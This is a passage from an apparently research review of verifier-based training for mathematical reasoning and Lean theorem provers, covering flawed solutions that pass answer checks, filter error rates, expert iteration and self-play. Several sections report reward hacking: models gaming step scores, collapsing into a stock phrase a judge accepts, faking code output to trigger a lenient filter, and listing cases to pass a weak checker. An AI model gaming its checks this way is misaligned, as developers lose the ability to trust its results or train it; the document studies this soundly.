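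Wang and colleagues found the opposite pattern. In their pair of small models, the 26% rate belongs to the one trained by reinforcement learning on final answers, and the 16% rate to the standard instruction-tuned version. Each model got few answers right, so the difference is between about 7 flawed solutions in 27 and 4 in 25. The models also had different training, and neither was the starting point for the other. The evidence doesn't settle whether training on final answers raises or lowers the share of flawed solutions, but such solutions clearly still occur after it.

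A second filter can remove some of the flawed solutions that reach the right answer. Ye and colleagues used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, to rank the right-answer solutions and discard the worse half. This removed 66% of the solutions that Claude had judged flawed, whereas discarding half at random would remove 50%. It would lower the flawed share from 26% to about 18%. After training with this filter, the final rate of flawed solutions was 6%, compared with 8% for GRPO alone, and average accuracy rose from 49.9% to 51.7%. Adding the step scores directly to the reward worked badly because the model learned to game them.

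### Rewarding the whole solution

Mang and colleagues also replaced the answer check during training. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point grading rubric for each problem, with criteria aimed at the flaws in their taxonomy. They then trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model to apply the rubrics, using Gemini's scores as examples. In reinforcement learning, the solver's reward was this model's score, rescaled from 0–10 to 0–1, instead of a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rest of the training setup stayed the same.

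| AIME 2024, 1,024 attempts per problem | Trained on answers | Trained on rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer at least once | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Right answer with reasoning that Gemini approved | 26.7% | 62.6% |

This test has only 30 problems, so the second row shows a rise from about 8 problems to about 19. Across the benchmarks, miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell by about half. But errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions with more room for mistakes.

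The 71% figure probably overstates how well the method works. It excludes every flawed solution to which Gemini gave full marks, on the grounds that a rubric reward cannot correct those. But the rubric-trained model had learned to earn high marks on Gemini's rubrics, so the figure may exclude more of its flawed solutions.

The human labels show a much smaller change. Annotators found flaws in 152 of 403 solutions with correct answers from the answer-trained model (38%) and in 153 of 457 from the rubric-trained model (33%), a difference that could be due to chance. The rubric-trained model produced more sound solutions, but about the same number of flawed ones.

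The gain in accuracy is harder to attribute. Rubrics penalize false accepts, but they also give partial credit to attempts that an answer check would score zero, and they pass on some of the mathematical knowledge of a much stronger teacher model. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the rubric format from that of the teacher. Their experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from removing false accepts. Some false accepts also remained, since 17.6% of the solutions that earned the top score of 10 were flawed.

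## How much do filter errors harm training?

Researchers can isolate the effect of filter errors by training the same model on the same problems several times and changing only the filter. Most of these experiments use programming or informal mathematics, and they train with GRPO or a close relative instead of expert iteration. In some, a model learns almost as well with a filter that is wrong 30% of the time as with an accurate one. In others, a judge that seems fairly accurate leaves the model worse than it was before training. The kind of errors the filter makes explains much of this apparent conflict.

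### Random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. Each problem has three unit tests, which run the program and check its output, and the reward was the share of tests passed. Each time the model made a group of attempts at a problem, the team reversed all of the group's test results with a fixed probability. They scored the trained models on 90 other problems, using the true test results.

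Without filter errors, the model's score rose from 0.487 at the start of training to 0.890 late in training. Compared with this error-free run, the late score was less than 0.01 lower at error rates up to 20% and about 0.02 lower at 30%, but it dropped sharply at 40%. These estimates are rough. At a 20% error rate, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a decrease of 0.029 to an increase of 0.018.

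They also ran a small check on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The model's peak validation score was 0.540 before training, 0.600 after training with clean rewards, 0.604 with 5% errors and 0.603 with 30%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the three trained models differ by less than one question in 198.

GRPO's tolerance of these errors has a simple explanation. It scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, so reversing every result reverses the sign of each attempt's weight and leaves its size unchanged. If A is the correct weight and the reversal happens with probability p, the expected weight is

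(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

When 30% of groups have their pass/fail labels reversed, the average update still points in the right direction, at 40% of its normal strength. Reversing a group in which every attempt fails does no harm, because the weights are zero whether all attempts are marked as failing or all as passing.

Expert iteration doesn't have this protection, because it trains on the attempts that pass the filter. Suppose the model solves a problem once in a thousand tries. If the filter reversed its verdicts on 30% of groups, about 99.8% of the accepted attempts at that problem would be invalid. The GRPO results are therefore weak evidence that expert iteration would tolerate the same errors.

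Reversing whole groups also seems to be one of the milder kinds of error. Plesner's team compared four kinds at a rate of 10%, with these final scores:

| What the error reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every result in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All of one attempt's results | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single results, independently | 0.852 | 0.864 |

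Many of these figures come from only one or two runs. Still, errors that affect attempts individually appear to harm training more, probably because they change which attempts in a group look best.

In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, random false accepts and random false rejects do equal damage, because the speed of learning is proportional to 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. In practice, false accepts seem slightly worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports a programming experiment by Rad's team in which the two error rates summed to 0.7. The trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejects, 14.6 when most were false accepts, and 20.8 when there were no errors. The gap should be much wider in expert iteration, where random false rejects only shrink the training set but false accepts add invalid solutions to it.

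### Wrong answer keys

When an answer key is wrong, the filter rejects every correct solution to that problem and accepts the same wrong answer each time, so these errors don't average out as random errors do.

Some early results suggested that training on wrong answers did little harm. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model on answers that were supposedly all wrong, and its score on the MATH-500 benchmark came within 5% of that of a model trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined the same data and found that many of the "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker missed an equivalent expression. They removed 16.4% of the data and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. It scored lower than the model trained on correct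 answers, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC.

Even so, the model trained on wrong answers did better on single attempts than the untrained one. A reward for putting the final answer in a box produced similar or larger gains. For this model, much of the improvement evidently doesn't depend on whether the rewarded answers are right, so a badly flawed filter can look harmless. Experiments on Qwen models therefore need a format-only reward as a second baseline.

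Zhu and Kang also varied the share of wrong answers. The loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. The 1.5-point loss is close to what Plesner's team found at the same rate, despite the two papers' contrasting titles. Random integers did much more harm than the model's own wrong answers, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before training. One possible reason is that when only one attempt in a group of 16 matches a random number, GRPO weights it heavily, although it is almost certainly wrong.

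Naturally occurring mistakes also harm training. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often a filter errs, they can try to adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed two ways to do this. Let a be the chance that the filter accepts an invalid attempt and b the chance that it rejects a valid one. The first method replaces the reward r with

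(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted attempt gets a reward of about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. The average reward is then exactly 1 for valid attempts and 0 for invalid ones, as it would be with a perfect filter.

The second method needs only the false-reject rate, b. It gives accepted attempts a weight of b (0.2 in this example) and rejected attempts a weight of b − 1 (−0.8). Valid attempts then have an average weight of zero and invalid ones −0.7, so the model learns by making invalid attempts less likely. This is convenient for informal mathematics, where developers can estimate b by having a second model recheck some rejected answers.

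Both correction methods assume that errors are random, but Cai and colleagues also tested them on non-random errors. Their filter accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending partly on the format. Without correction, training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 20.3 to 17.6. With the two corrections, the score rose to 31.2 and 31.9.

The corrections may not account for all of that recovery. GRPO usually rescales rewards within each group, which would cancel the first correction entirely. Cai's team avoided this by passing the corrected weights directly to the training objective, so the corrected runs also skipped the rescaling. Zhu and Kang tried the second method with half the answer key wrong and found no consistent improvement, even though they supplied the true error rates. An overall error rate doesn't identify which accepted answers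 are wrong, so it can't be used to correct mistakes that always favour the same answer.

### Model judges

Some answers are too complicated for a simple comparison, so developers use a language model to judge whether they match the answer key. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), the answers include matrices, sets and piecewise functions. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three filters, on these problems and on competition problems with mostly numerical answers. Before training, the model averaged 13.3 across several mathematics and science benchmarks.

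| Filter | Trained on mostly numerical answers | Trained on complex answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| Small judge (1.5 billion parameters) | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| Large judge (GPT-OSS-120B) | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The small judge agreed with human annotators on 83% of a test set that contained only cases on which the rule-based checker and another judge, OpenAI's o3, had disagreed. Yet training against the small judge on complex answers made the model worse. Aggarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that even slight imperfections can do serious damage, but the 83% doesn't measure the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers. The rule-based checker agreed with the annotators on just 6% of the same cases and still trained a better model than the small judge did. Agreement on a fixed set of answers was a poor guide to how each filter would work in training.

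With the small judge, the model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 12.5 to 0.4. This drop is consistent with the model having learned to produce answers the judge wrongly accepted, although it doesn't prove it. A weak training signal would explain slow progress, but not the loss of skills the model already had.

Plesner and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they replaced the unit tests with judges that predicted the test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the programming model peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 peak with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the model peaked early at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of correct results, but a larger share of the results the smaller judge accepted were wrong.

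Other experiments show the exploitation directly. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which 94% of the model's outputs became a stock opening phrase that the judge accepted. In another, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses. With a small judge as the only filter, all four models that Cai's team trained did worse on average than with a rule-based checker, and one ended below its starting score.

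### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues tested this distinction by adding errors to an otherwise perfect filter. They trained models to add and subtract long decimals, since every answer could be checked exactly. Random errors delayed training but had little effect on the final result. Errors did much more harm when the filter accepted any response that contained a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi's review, accuracy was 85.6% with the perfect filter, 64.3% when the word was a polite opening, and 0.6% when it was the name of a programming language.

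The two words affected training differently because of the habits that came with them. The first came with a polite opening, after which the model could still do the arithmetic. To use the second, the model started writing code and making up the output instead of doing the arithmetic.

Egashira's team measured this with what they call conditional advantage, the average weight that a perfect filter would give to responses containing the trigger. Common triggers with a negative average led to collapse, and those with a positive average led to a plateau, where progress stops early. Rare triggers with a positive average tended to spread as the model improved and also caused plateaus. Rare triggers with a negative average mostly disappeared before they did damage.

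The filter's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much it harmed training. One filter accepted any answer close enough to the right one, whether too high or too low. Within about 50 steps it was accepting nearly everything, and training stalled. The team then halved the accepted range by allowing errors in only one direction. The new filter accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the trained models were worse, apparently because it pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

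Consistent false rejects did much less harm. In an extreme case, the filter rejected every answer written in English, which at first included almost every correct answer. One model switched to Chinese and the other added odd words that confused the language detector, and both then learned the arithmetic. A model can usually get around a false reject by writing a valid solution in another form, so it still has an incentive to solve the problem, whereas a false accept lets it get the reward without solving anything.

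Rule-based answer checkers mostly make this safer kind of mistake. *Checking the Checkers* found that their precision in mathematics is 99% or higher, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. In the audit in *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), most of the errors came from trivial details such as a final full stop or a line break, which a model can learn to leave out. These figures are based only on final answers, so they don't account for flawed reasoning.

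A prover can often stay within Lean's time limit in the same way, by writing a proof that checks faster, unless the theorem has no fast proof. Egashira et al. note that a model gets no useful signal on a type of problem if the filter rejects every solution to it.

### Exploitable and harmless errors in real checkers

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a checker with a loophole other than a planted trigger word. Each problem describes several trains and labels them eastbound or westbound, and the model must find a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker only tests whether the rule gives the right labels, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains one by one. A stricter checker also renames the trains and applies the rule again, which makes such lists fail.

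Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model were trained, one with a weaker checker and one with a stricter checker. With the weaker checker, the reward and the score under the stricter checker rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the stricter score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the stricter checker as the filter, the gap stayed near zero. The weaker checker made no logical mistakes, but it tested something easier than the intended task. Lean has the same weakness when a formal statement doesn't match the problem its author intended.

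Their evidence from released models is less clear. GPT-5 mini used no such shortcuts at low reasoning effort but more than 80 across 1,000 problems at high effort. Models without this kind of training used none, but neither did two of the three Olmo models that had it. The third, which had trained for longer, used 13.

The developers would not have noticed the problem from the rising reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that, in its setting, even the complete training record does not help detect wrongly accepted responses. Developers need an independent check, and using a better filter on some training steps can also help. In Egashira's experiments, using a perfect filter on one step in ten largely prevented plateaus, but it had to be used on half the steps to prevent collapse.

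Consistent false accepts are not always exploitable, though. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP problems. Some runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and others used a separate set of about 105 per problem. The original tests accept the same faulty programs every time and inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new problems, the models trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower than those trained with the larger set, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference.

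Some of the disputed programs were correct, but Zhang judged about 48% of them to be wrong. Their share did not grow over 400 training steps, and the untrained model was already making the same mistakes. The faulty programs showed no sign of a common trick, so learning a mistake on one problem did little to help the model pass the tests on another. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might still find such a trick, but without one, repeatable errors were fairly harmless in this experiment.

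Flawed solutions that pass a final-answer check probably fall in between. A coincidence that makes one calculation come out right won't help on other problems, but assuming a pattern holds after three examples can earn rewards on many of them, so training could make that habit more common.

### Training on the model's own majority vote

When there is no answer key, a model can attempt a problem many times and treat its most common answer as correct. In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list this among the methods for training without outside labels, and warn that the model's own labels can become less accurate as problems get harder.

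Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 30% of the time. With enough attempts, the right answer will win the vote, and training will make it more common. If the percentages are reversed, training will reinforce the wrong answer unless learning on other problems changes which answer is more common. Once all the attempts agree, GRPO has no training signal. A model that gave the same answer to every problem would also receive full reward.

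These false accepts are especially easy to learn because the filter rewards whatever the model already produces most often. Zhu and Kang's experiment comes close to the worst case, since their wrong labels were the starting model's own mistakes. Trained on these labels, the model had an average reward 149% higher than when it trained on correct answers, and its outputs were less varied. When it was allowed several attempts per problem, the share of problems it solved was up to 6.1 points lower than before training.

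Majority votes can work well when they come from a stronger model that isn't being trained. GPT-OSS-120B produced the answer key for Aggarwal's complex problems. It attempted each problem eight times, and the team kept only the problems where at least five answers agreed. Some of those answers are probably wrong, but the smaller model could not change them by becoming more confident in its own mistakes. Lean provides the same independence without a stronger model, because it rejects an invalid proof no matter how often the prover writes it.

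## What can expert iteration learn when every accepted proof is valid?

A sound filter stops a model from learning invalid proofs, but that alone doesn't make the model better at finding valid ones. The clearest evidence that expert iteration does make a model better at finding proofs is still the 2022 experiment by Polu and colleagues. They compared expert iteration with giving the same prover more attempts without retraining, which shows what the retraining added. Their prover is weak by current standards, so its scores are now only of historical interest.

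### The 2022 experiment

Polu and colleagues trained their 774-million-parameter model on web text and mathematical writing, then on human proofs from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. During the search, the model proposed tactics and estimated how many more each unfinished goal would need. These estimates determined which goal the search worked on next.

In each round, the system ran one search for each of about 25,000 Mathlib theorems and kept the proofs that Lean accepted. The team then retrained the base model on the human proofs and every distinct proof step found so far. If they had kept duplicates, a routine tactic rediscovered in every round would probably have crowded out tactics found only once.

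Eight rounds improved the model's results on held-out Mathlib theorems:

| Searches per theorem | Before | After | Reduction in unsolved theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.3% | 62.6% | 14% |
| 8 | 66.3% | 70.7% | 13% |
| 64 | 72.0% | 75.8% | 14% |

Both models had trained on the same human proofs, so the improvement came from the model's own output, which by the end made up more than 90% of the training data. Some of this output was new even for theorems whose human proofs the model had seen. For example, the human proof that a product of inverses equals the inverse of the product handles the case where some factor is zero separately, but the model found a shorter proof by induction.

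The model was trained on both successful tactics and estimates of how far each goal was from a proof, so the experiment doesn't show whether it got better at proposing steps, at choosing where to search, or both.

### Retraining compared with more attempts

A prover can also solve more theorems by trying more often. Polu and colleagues therefore ran a second loop without retraining, in which the first model kept searching for proofs of the held-out theorems. They counted a theorem as solved once a model had proved it in any round. By this measure, expert iteration improved substantially faster than sampling alone.

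Expert iteration also used more compute, because it had to search for training proofs and retrain the model. To allow for this, the team fitted a curve to the sampling-only results and estimated how well that loop would have done if it had used the extra compute on the held-out theorems. Expert iteration still did much better. The estimate is an extrapolation, but the comparison is demanding for expert iteration because it counts all the training compute against one set of test theorems, even though the trained prover can attempt other theorems without more training.

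Counting successes across rounds favours expert iteration somewhat, because several slightly different models tend to solve more theorems in total than one model making repeated attempts. But the table above compares single models and still shows a gain at every number of searches, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### From easy theorems to harder ones

The difficulty of Mathlib theorems is hard to measure, so Polu and colleagues also built a generator of inequalities. It starts from standard results, such as the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, and combines them by operations such as addition and multiplication. A statement's depth is the number of combinations, from 0 to 6. They generated 5,600 statements without proofs, 800 at each depth, and gave the model proofs of 100 other statements at depth 1.

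Expert iteration eventually proved six of the 800 statements at depth 6, while the sampling-only loop proved none. The model had seen no inequality proofs deeper than 1 except those it had found itself, so proofs at intermediate depths most likely helped it reach the deepest ones. But six is a small number, and each statement got only one search per round, so sampling on a much larger scale might have found a proof too.

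For competition mathematics, Polu and colleagues wrote 327 formal statements by hand, mostly from two textbooks for contest students. The model solved only 100 of them, even with eight searches per statement in every round. The team suspected the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty.

Adding these problems and the inequalities to the Mathlib theorems still improved results on miniF2F. With one search per problem, the starting model solved 25.9% of the test set. Expert iteration raised this to 27.2% with Mathlib theorems alone and 29.6% with the full collection. With 64 searches per problem, expert iteration on the full collection raised the score from 33.6% to 36.6%, or about seven more problems. On held-out Mathlib theorems, training on the full collection gave slightly worse results than training on Mathlib alone, so the benefit depended on matching the training problems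 to the test.

The prover also could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning, even though the full run used about 2,000 A100 GPU-days.

### Can self-training go beyond the starting model?

A common objection to self-training is that it only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. If so, the trained model should do better with one attempt, but the starting model should catch up when both have many.

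In Polu and colleagues' experiment, the starting model still trailed the trained model when both had 64 searches per theorem. This allowed extensive search, with up to 4,096 tactics sampled per search, or about 262,000 per theorem. The trained model's lead fell from 6.3 percentage points to 3.8 as the number of searches rose to 64, but there were also fewer unsolved theorems left to prove. Retraining reduced the number of unsolved theorems by about 14% in both comparisons, so there is little sign that its benefit was disappearing.

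These results don't rule out the objection entirely, because the starting model might catch up after thousands of searches. But the depth-6 inequalities show why a practical limit matters. Someone who can run only a hundred searches can't expect the starting model to prove a theorem that might take it a million.

In expert iteration, the model improves using more than its own knowledge. Lean checks which of its attempts work, people choose the theorems or write the program that generates them, and the search finds new combinations of steps. The objection that a model cannot learn anything new from its own output is stronger against a model that trains on its own unchecked answers, because that model receives none of this outside information.

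### Expert iteration at larger scale

Goedel-Prover applied the loop to a much larger collection of statements, most of them autoformalized. Lin and colleagues took their first set of proofs from another prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, and then trained their own models from the same base model that DeepSeek had used. The resulting prover overtook the one that had supplied its first proofs:

| Attempts per miniF2F problem | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | Goedel-Prover |
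|---|---|---|
| 32 | 50.0% | 57.6% |
| 3,200 | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| 25,600 | 58.5% | 64.7% |

Goedel-Prover solved more problems with 32 attempts than the older prover did with 3,200, and it kept most of its lead at 25,600. This suggests that it did more than learn to reproduce its teacher's proofs reliably. But it also trained on a different set of statements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeated rounds of expert iteration.

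The round-by-round counts show how much the supply of statements mattered. Throughout the project, the team attempted the same 140,000 statements from a collection called Lean Workbook. The number solved rose from 20,600 to 29,700 over eight rounds, although some of that increase came simply from more attempts. The pool of other statements stayed at 882,000 from the fourth round to the sixth, and the number solved rose only 4%, from 425,800 to 443,200. When the team expanded the pool to 1.64 million, the number solved doubled to 887,700.

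AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, used far more statements and a stronger search. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). A language model translated about a million problems written in natural language into some 80 million formal statements. A 3-billion-parameter network guided a tree search and was then trained on the results. This is close to the original expert iteration, which Anthony and colleagues used for Hex.

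AlphaProof chose at random whether to try to prove or disprove each statement. This makes a mistranslated statement useful even if it is false. For example, a prover could learn from the false version of the logarithm exercise by disproving it.

The main training phase started from a network that had learned only from human proofs and took about 80,000 TPU-days (days of computing on one of Google's AI chips). Success rates on held-out competition problems rose throughout. The final version solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, excluding geometry, with 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search. This is further evidence that training does more than reduce the search needed to use existing abilities.

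For the hardest problems, the AlphaProof team ran the same loop again on variants of a single target, such as special cases and generalizations. AlphaProof solved 43.7% of past IMO problems with 12 TPU-hours of search per problem, and 58.3% with up to 500 TPU-days of this targeted training. It used up to about a thousand times as much compute, so the figures don't show how much of the gain longer searches could have produced.

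AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 IMO this way, each after two or three days of training. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

### Provers in late 2026

Competition problems no longer distinguish the best provers. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five systems that solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of formalized problems from a difficult undergraduate competition. At best, AlphaProof solved 56.1% of a held-out part of the same benchmark.

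Some of the strongest current results come from general-purpose language models. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, gave such models a proof file to edit, a way to search Mathlib, and Lean's error messages. The models kept working until a checker accepted the proof or the budget ran out. With one run per problem, GPT-5.5 solved 670 PutnamBench problems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems from the 2026 IMO for about $8 each, and 90 of the 100 problems in FATE-X, a set of algebra problems at or above the level of doctoral qualifying exams. It also settled eight problems listed as open in a public collection of formal conjectures.

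Solutions to old Putnam problems have been public for years, so the models may have seen them during training. That can't explain the IMO result, because GPT-5.6 Sol is older than the 2026 problems.

Provers can now formalize research mathematics too. Axiom Prover was the top system on a leaderboard published by Lean in November 2026, with 264 theorems solved. Those theorems include Wang and Zahl's result on the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

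These achievements provide little evidence about expert iteration itself. Developers of leading general models don't disclose enough about how they train them to show how much the models learned from proofs that Lean accepted. While the models work on a problem, Lean also helps by reporting errors that they can fix.

*LEAP* (2026) measured how much this feedback helps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20.0% of the test problems with 128 independent attempts at each, and 36.6% with a single attempt that it could revise up to 20 times using Lean's error messages. Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialized successor to Goedel-Prover, did not benefit from the same feedback. A model that has learned to write complete proofs may still be poor at repairing them, and *Compile to Compress* uses expert iteration to teach that skill.

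Specialized provers still learn from their own attempts, but often as one stage of training among several. *AIProver* (2026) describes how Mistral trained its prover Leanstral 1.5, first on 6.5 billion tokens of Lean text and on examples of agents working on Lean code, then by reinforcement learning with Lean as the main source of reward. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) also describes supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a valid proof and −1 for a failure. Its developers dropped any problem that the model had proved more than three times, to focus training on harder ones.

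Specialized training doesn't guarantee an advantage over general models. Leanstral 1.5 solved 34 of the FATE-X problems, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive general model, solved 43 with Moalla and colleagues' tools and a limit of about $14 per problem.

Repeated rounds can still improve a prover that starts at a much higher level than Polu and colleagues' model did. *OProver* (2026) gives miniF2F scores after each round, with 32 attempts per problem:

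| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 79.5% | 86.2% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| 32 billion parameters | 84.7% | 88.1% | 93.3% | – |

Neither model shows the steady decline in gains that *OptProver* found. OProver also retrieves earlier proofs and uses Lean's error messages to revise failed attempts, so its scores may not come only from retraining on valid proofs.

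Small research groups can now study expert iteration without AlphaProof's budget. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) built a similar search-based prover with openly available data and less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. It solved 50.8% of miniF2F with 16 attempts per problem, far below the best provers. They consider it an open question whether small models with search can match large general models with the same amount of compute.

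## Why does progress slow even when the checker is sound?

Expert iteration learns only from successful proofs, and new ones become scarce. The prover solves the easier problems in the early rounds, so a growing share of its later attempts goes to problems where almost every attempt fails. A sound checker rejects these failed attempts, but a rejection gives the prover no new proof to learn from.

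### Where the compute goes

*InternLM2.5-StepProver* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports in detail the compute used in a large expert iteration run. The prover tried to prove or disprove 82,275 autoformalized statements from the Lean-workbook-plus collection. In the first round, it spent at most 50 seconds on each. Settled statements were removed from the pool, and later rounds allowed more time for the rest, eventually up to an hour each.

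| | Statements | CPU days | Average per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved or disproved | 14,075 (17%) | 331 (1.5%) | 34 minutes |
| Still open at the end | 68,200 (83%) | 21,033 (98.5%) | 7.4 hours |

This split is uneven partly because the schedule drops settled problems and retries open ones with longer searches. Open problems would therefore use most of the compute in almost any run of this kind, but 98.5% of the search time still produced no training data.

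A bare rejection carries very little information. If a prover solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a failure is almost certain in advance and rules out only one of a vast number of possible proofs. A success on this problem carries about 10 bits of information, and a failure about 0.0014. Lean's error messages carry more information than a bare rejection, but plain expert iteration discards them.

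*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) reports that, at one point in training, its prover made 2.5 million attempts at 79,000 statements it had not yet proved, and 131 of the attempts produced valid proofs. At most 0.17% of the statements could therefore add a proof to the next round's training data. Retraining on so little barely changes the prover, so the next round fails on nearly all the same problems. This run used Isabelle, another proof assistant, with its most powerful automatic tactics switched off to save compute, which probably made successes rarer.

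### Plateaus and fresh starts

*OptProver* took a 7-billion-parameter prover that was good at olympiad problems and used expert iteration to adapt it to optimization, a university subject. Two rounds raised its pass@32 from 32% to 50% on a new benchmark of 400 problems, with most of the gain in the first round. The paper suggests that the first round solves the easy and moderate problems and leaves the hard ones for later. The prover may also have learned the subject's basic definitions and lemmas in that round, which it could only do once.

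Proofs from other sources don't easily make up for the shortage. The same team fine-tuned the starting model on about 43,000 proof steps from machine-formalized textbooks. Lean accepted these steps, but the model's scores fell. The team attributes the drop to a mismatch in style, in which the model learned to suggest steps that were valid but did not bring its own proofs closer to completion.

In *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL*, Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue instead that progress plateaus because the prover gets very good at certain kinds of proof and stops finding the other kinds that harder problems need. They trained BFS-Prover-V2, the model that OptProver started from, on about 3 million formal statements, with roughly 10 million searches per round.

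Whenever scores stall, the team has the current prover solve all its past problems again, which often yields shorter proofs. They then discard many of the proof steps, including those to which the prover assigns a high or very low probability, and train a fresh copy of the base model on the rest. The new model scores lower at first but overtakes the old one after a few more rounds.

This procedure changes the proofs, the selection of steps and the model's weights all at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused the improvement. The team also retrained whenever a round produced a lot of new data, and the paper includes no comparison run that continued as before. But the model beat its earlier peak without getting any larger, so model size can't have caused the plateau.

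### Generating problems of the right difficulty

Another way to get more successes is to create more problems that the prover can sometimes solve. Polu and colleagues used a hand-written generator of inequalities for this. Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) instead trains a language model to write the problems. The same model serves as the prover and as the *conjecturer*, which proposes new statements. Each round has four steps:

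1. The conjecturer receives a theorem, a proof that the prover found earlier and one lemma from that proof. It writes a new statement related to them.
2. The prover makes 32 attempts at each new statement and at each unproved statement in the original collection. A cap on the number of new statements keeps at least half the attempts on the original collection.
3. Lean checks the attempts. The prover trains on recent valid proofs of statements that it proved less than half the time.
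4. The conjecturer trains on those of its own statements that the prover proved at least once but in no more than 8 of the 32 attempts. The proof must also use the lemma from step 1.

For example, one theorem in the collection is that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² when x is between 0 and 1. From this, the conjecturer produced (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for the same x and every positive integer n. The new statement is harder, but a similar method proves it.

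The target in step 4 moves as the prover improves, because a statement no longer counts as a good example for the conjecturer once the prover can solve it in more than a quarter of its attempts. This kept the supply of usable problems high. In the Isabelle run, the prover solved at least 47% of the generated statements.

In the main Lean run, STP made 241 million proof attempts over 48 rounds and proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook. Dong and Ma describe this as double the best earlier result from expert iteration, Wu and colleagues' 13.1%. Wu and colleagues proved 10,880 of 82,275 statements, while STP proved about 25,400 of 89,221, which Dong and Ma selected by keeping one formal version of each problem in a larger collection. The different denominators don't explain the doubling, because 10,880 would still be 12.2% of 89,221.

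Other differences might explain some of it. STP started from a DeepSeek prover that had already been trained by expert iteration on LeanWorkbook and other problems, and it writes whole proofs, whereas Wu and colleagues' system searches one tactic at a time. Dong and Ma's own expert iteration runs are a fairer comparison, because they started from the same model as STP and had a similar number of attempts per round. STP proved clearly more statements than those runs. The paper's main graph shows the weaker of two versions of expert iteration, which attempts only the unproved statements. STP also beat the stronger version, which revisits every statement and keeps up to 16 proofs of each.

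In a similar test during the Isabelle run, Dong and Ma continued training from two checkpoints in the middle of STP training, each with and without generated problems. Progress was faster with the generated problems both times. These problems also helped on miniF2F, which is outside the original collection. A final model trained partly on their proofs solved 61.2% of miniF2F at pass@128, compared with 58.3% for one trained without them.

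### How generated problems degenerate

Lean checks every proof in this loop but can't determine whether a statement was worth proving. STP estimates that mainly from the prover's success rate, which can be low just because a statement is awkward.

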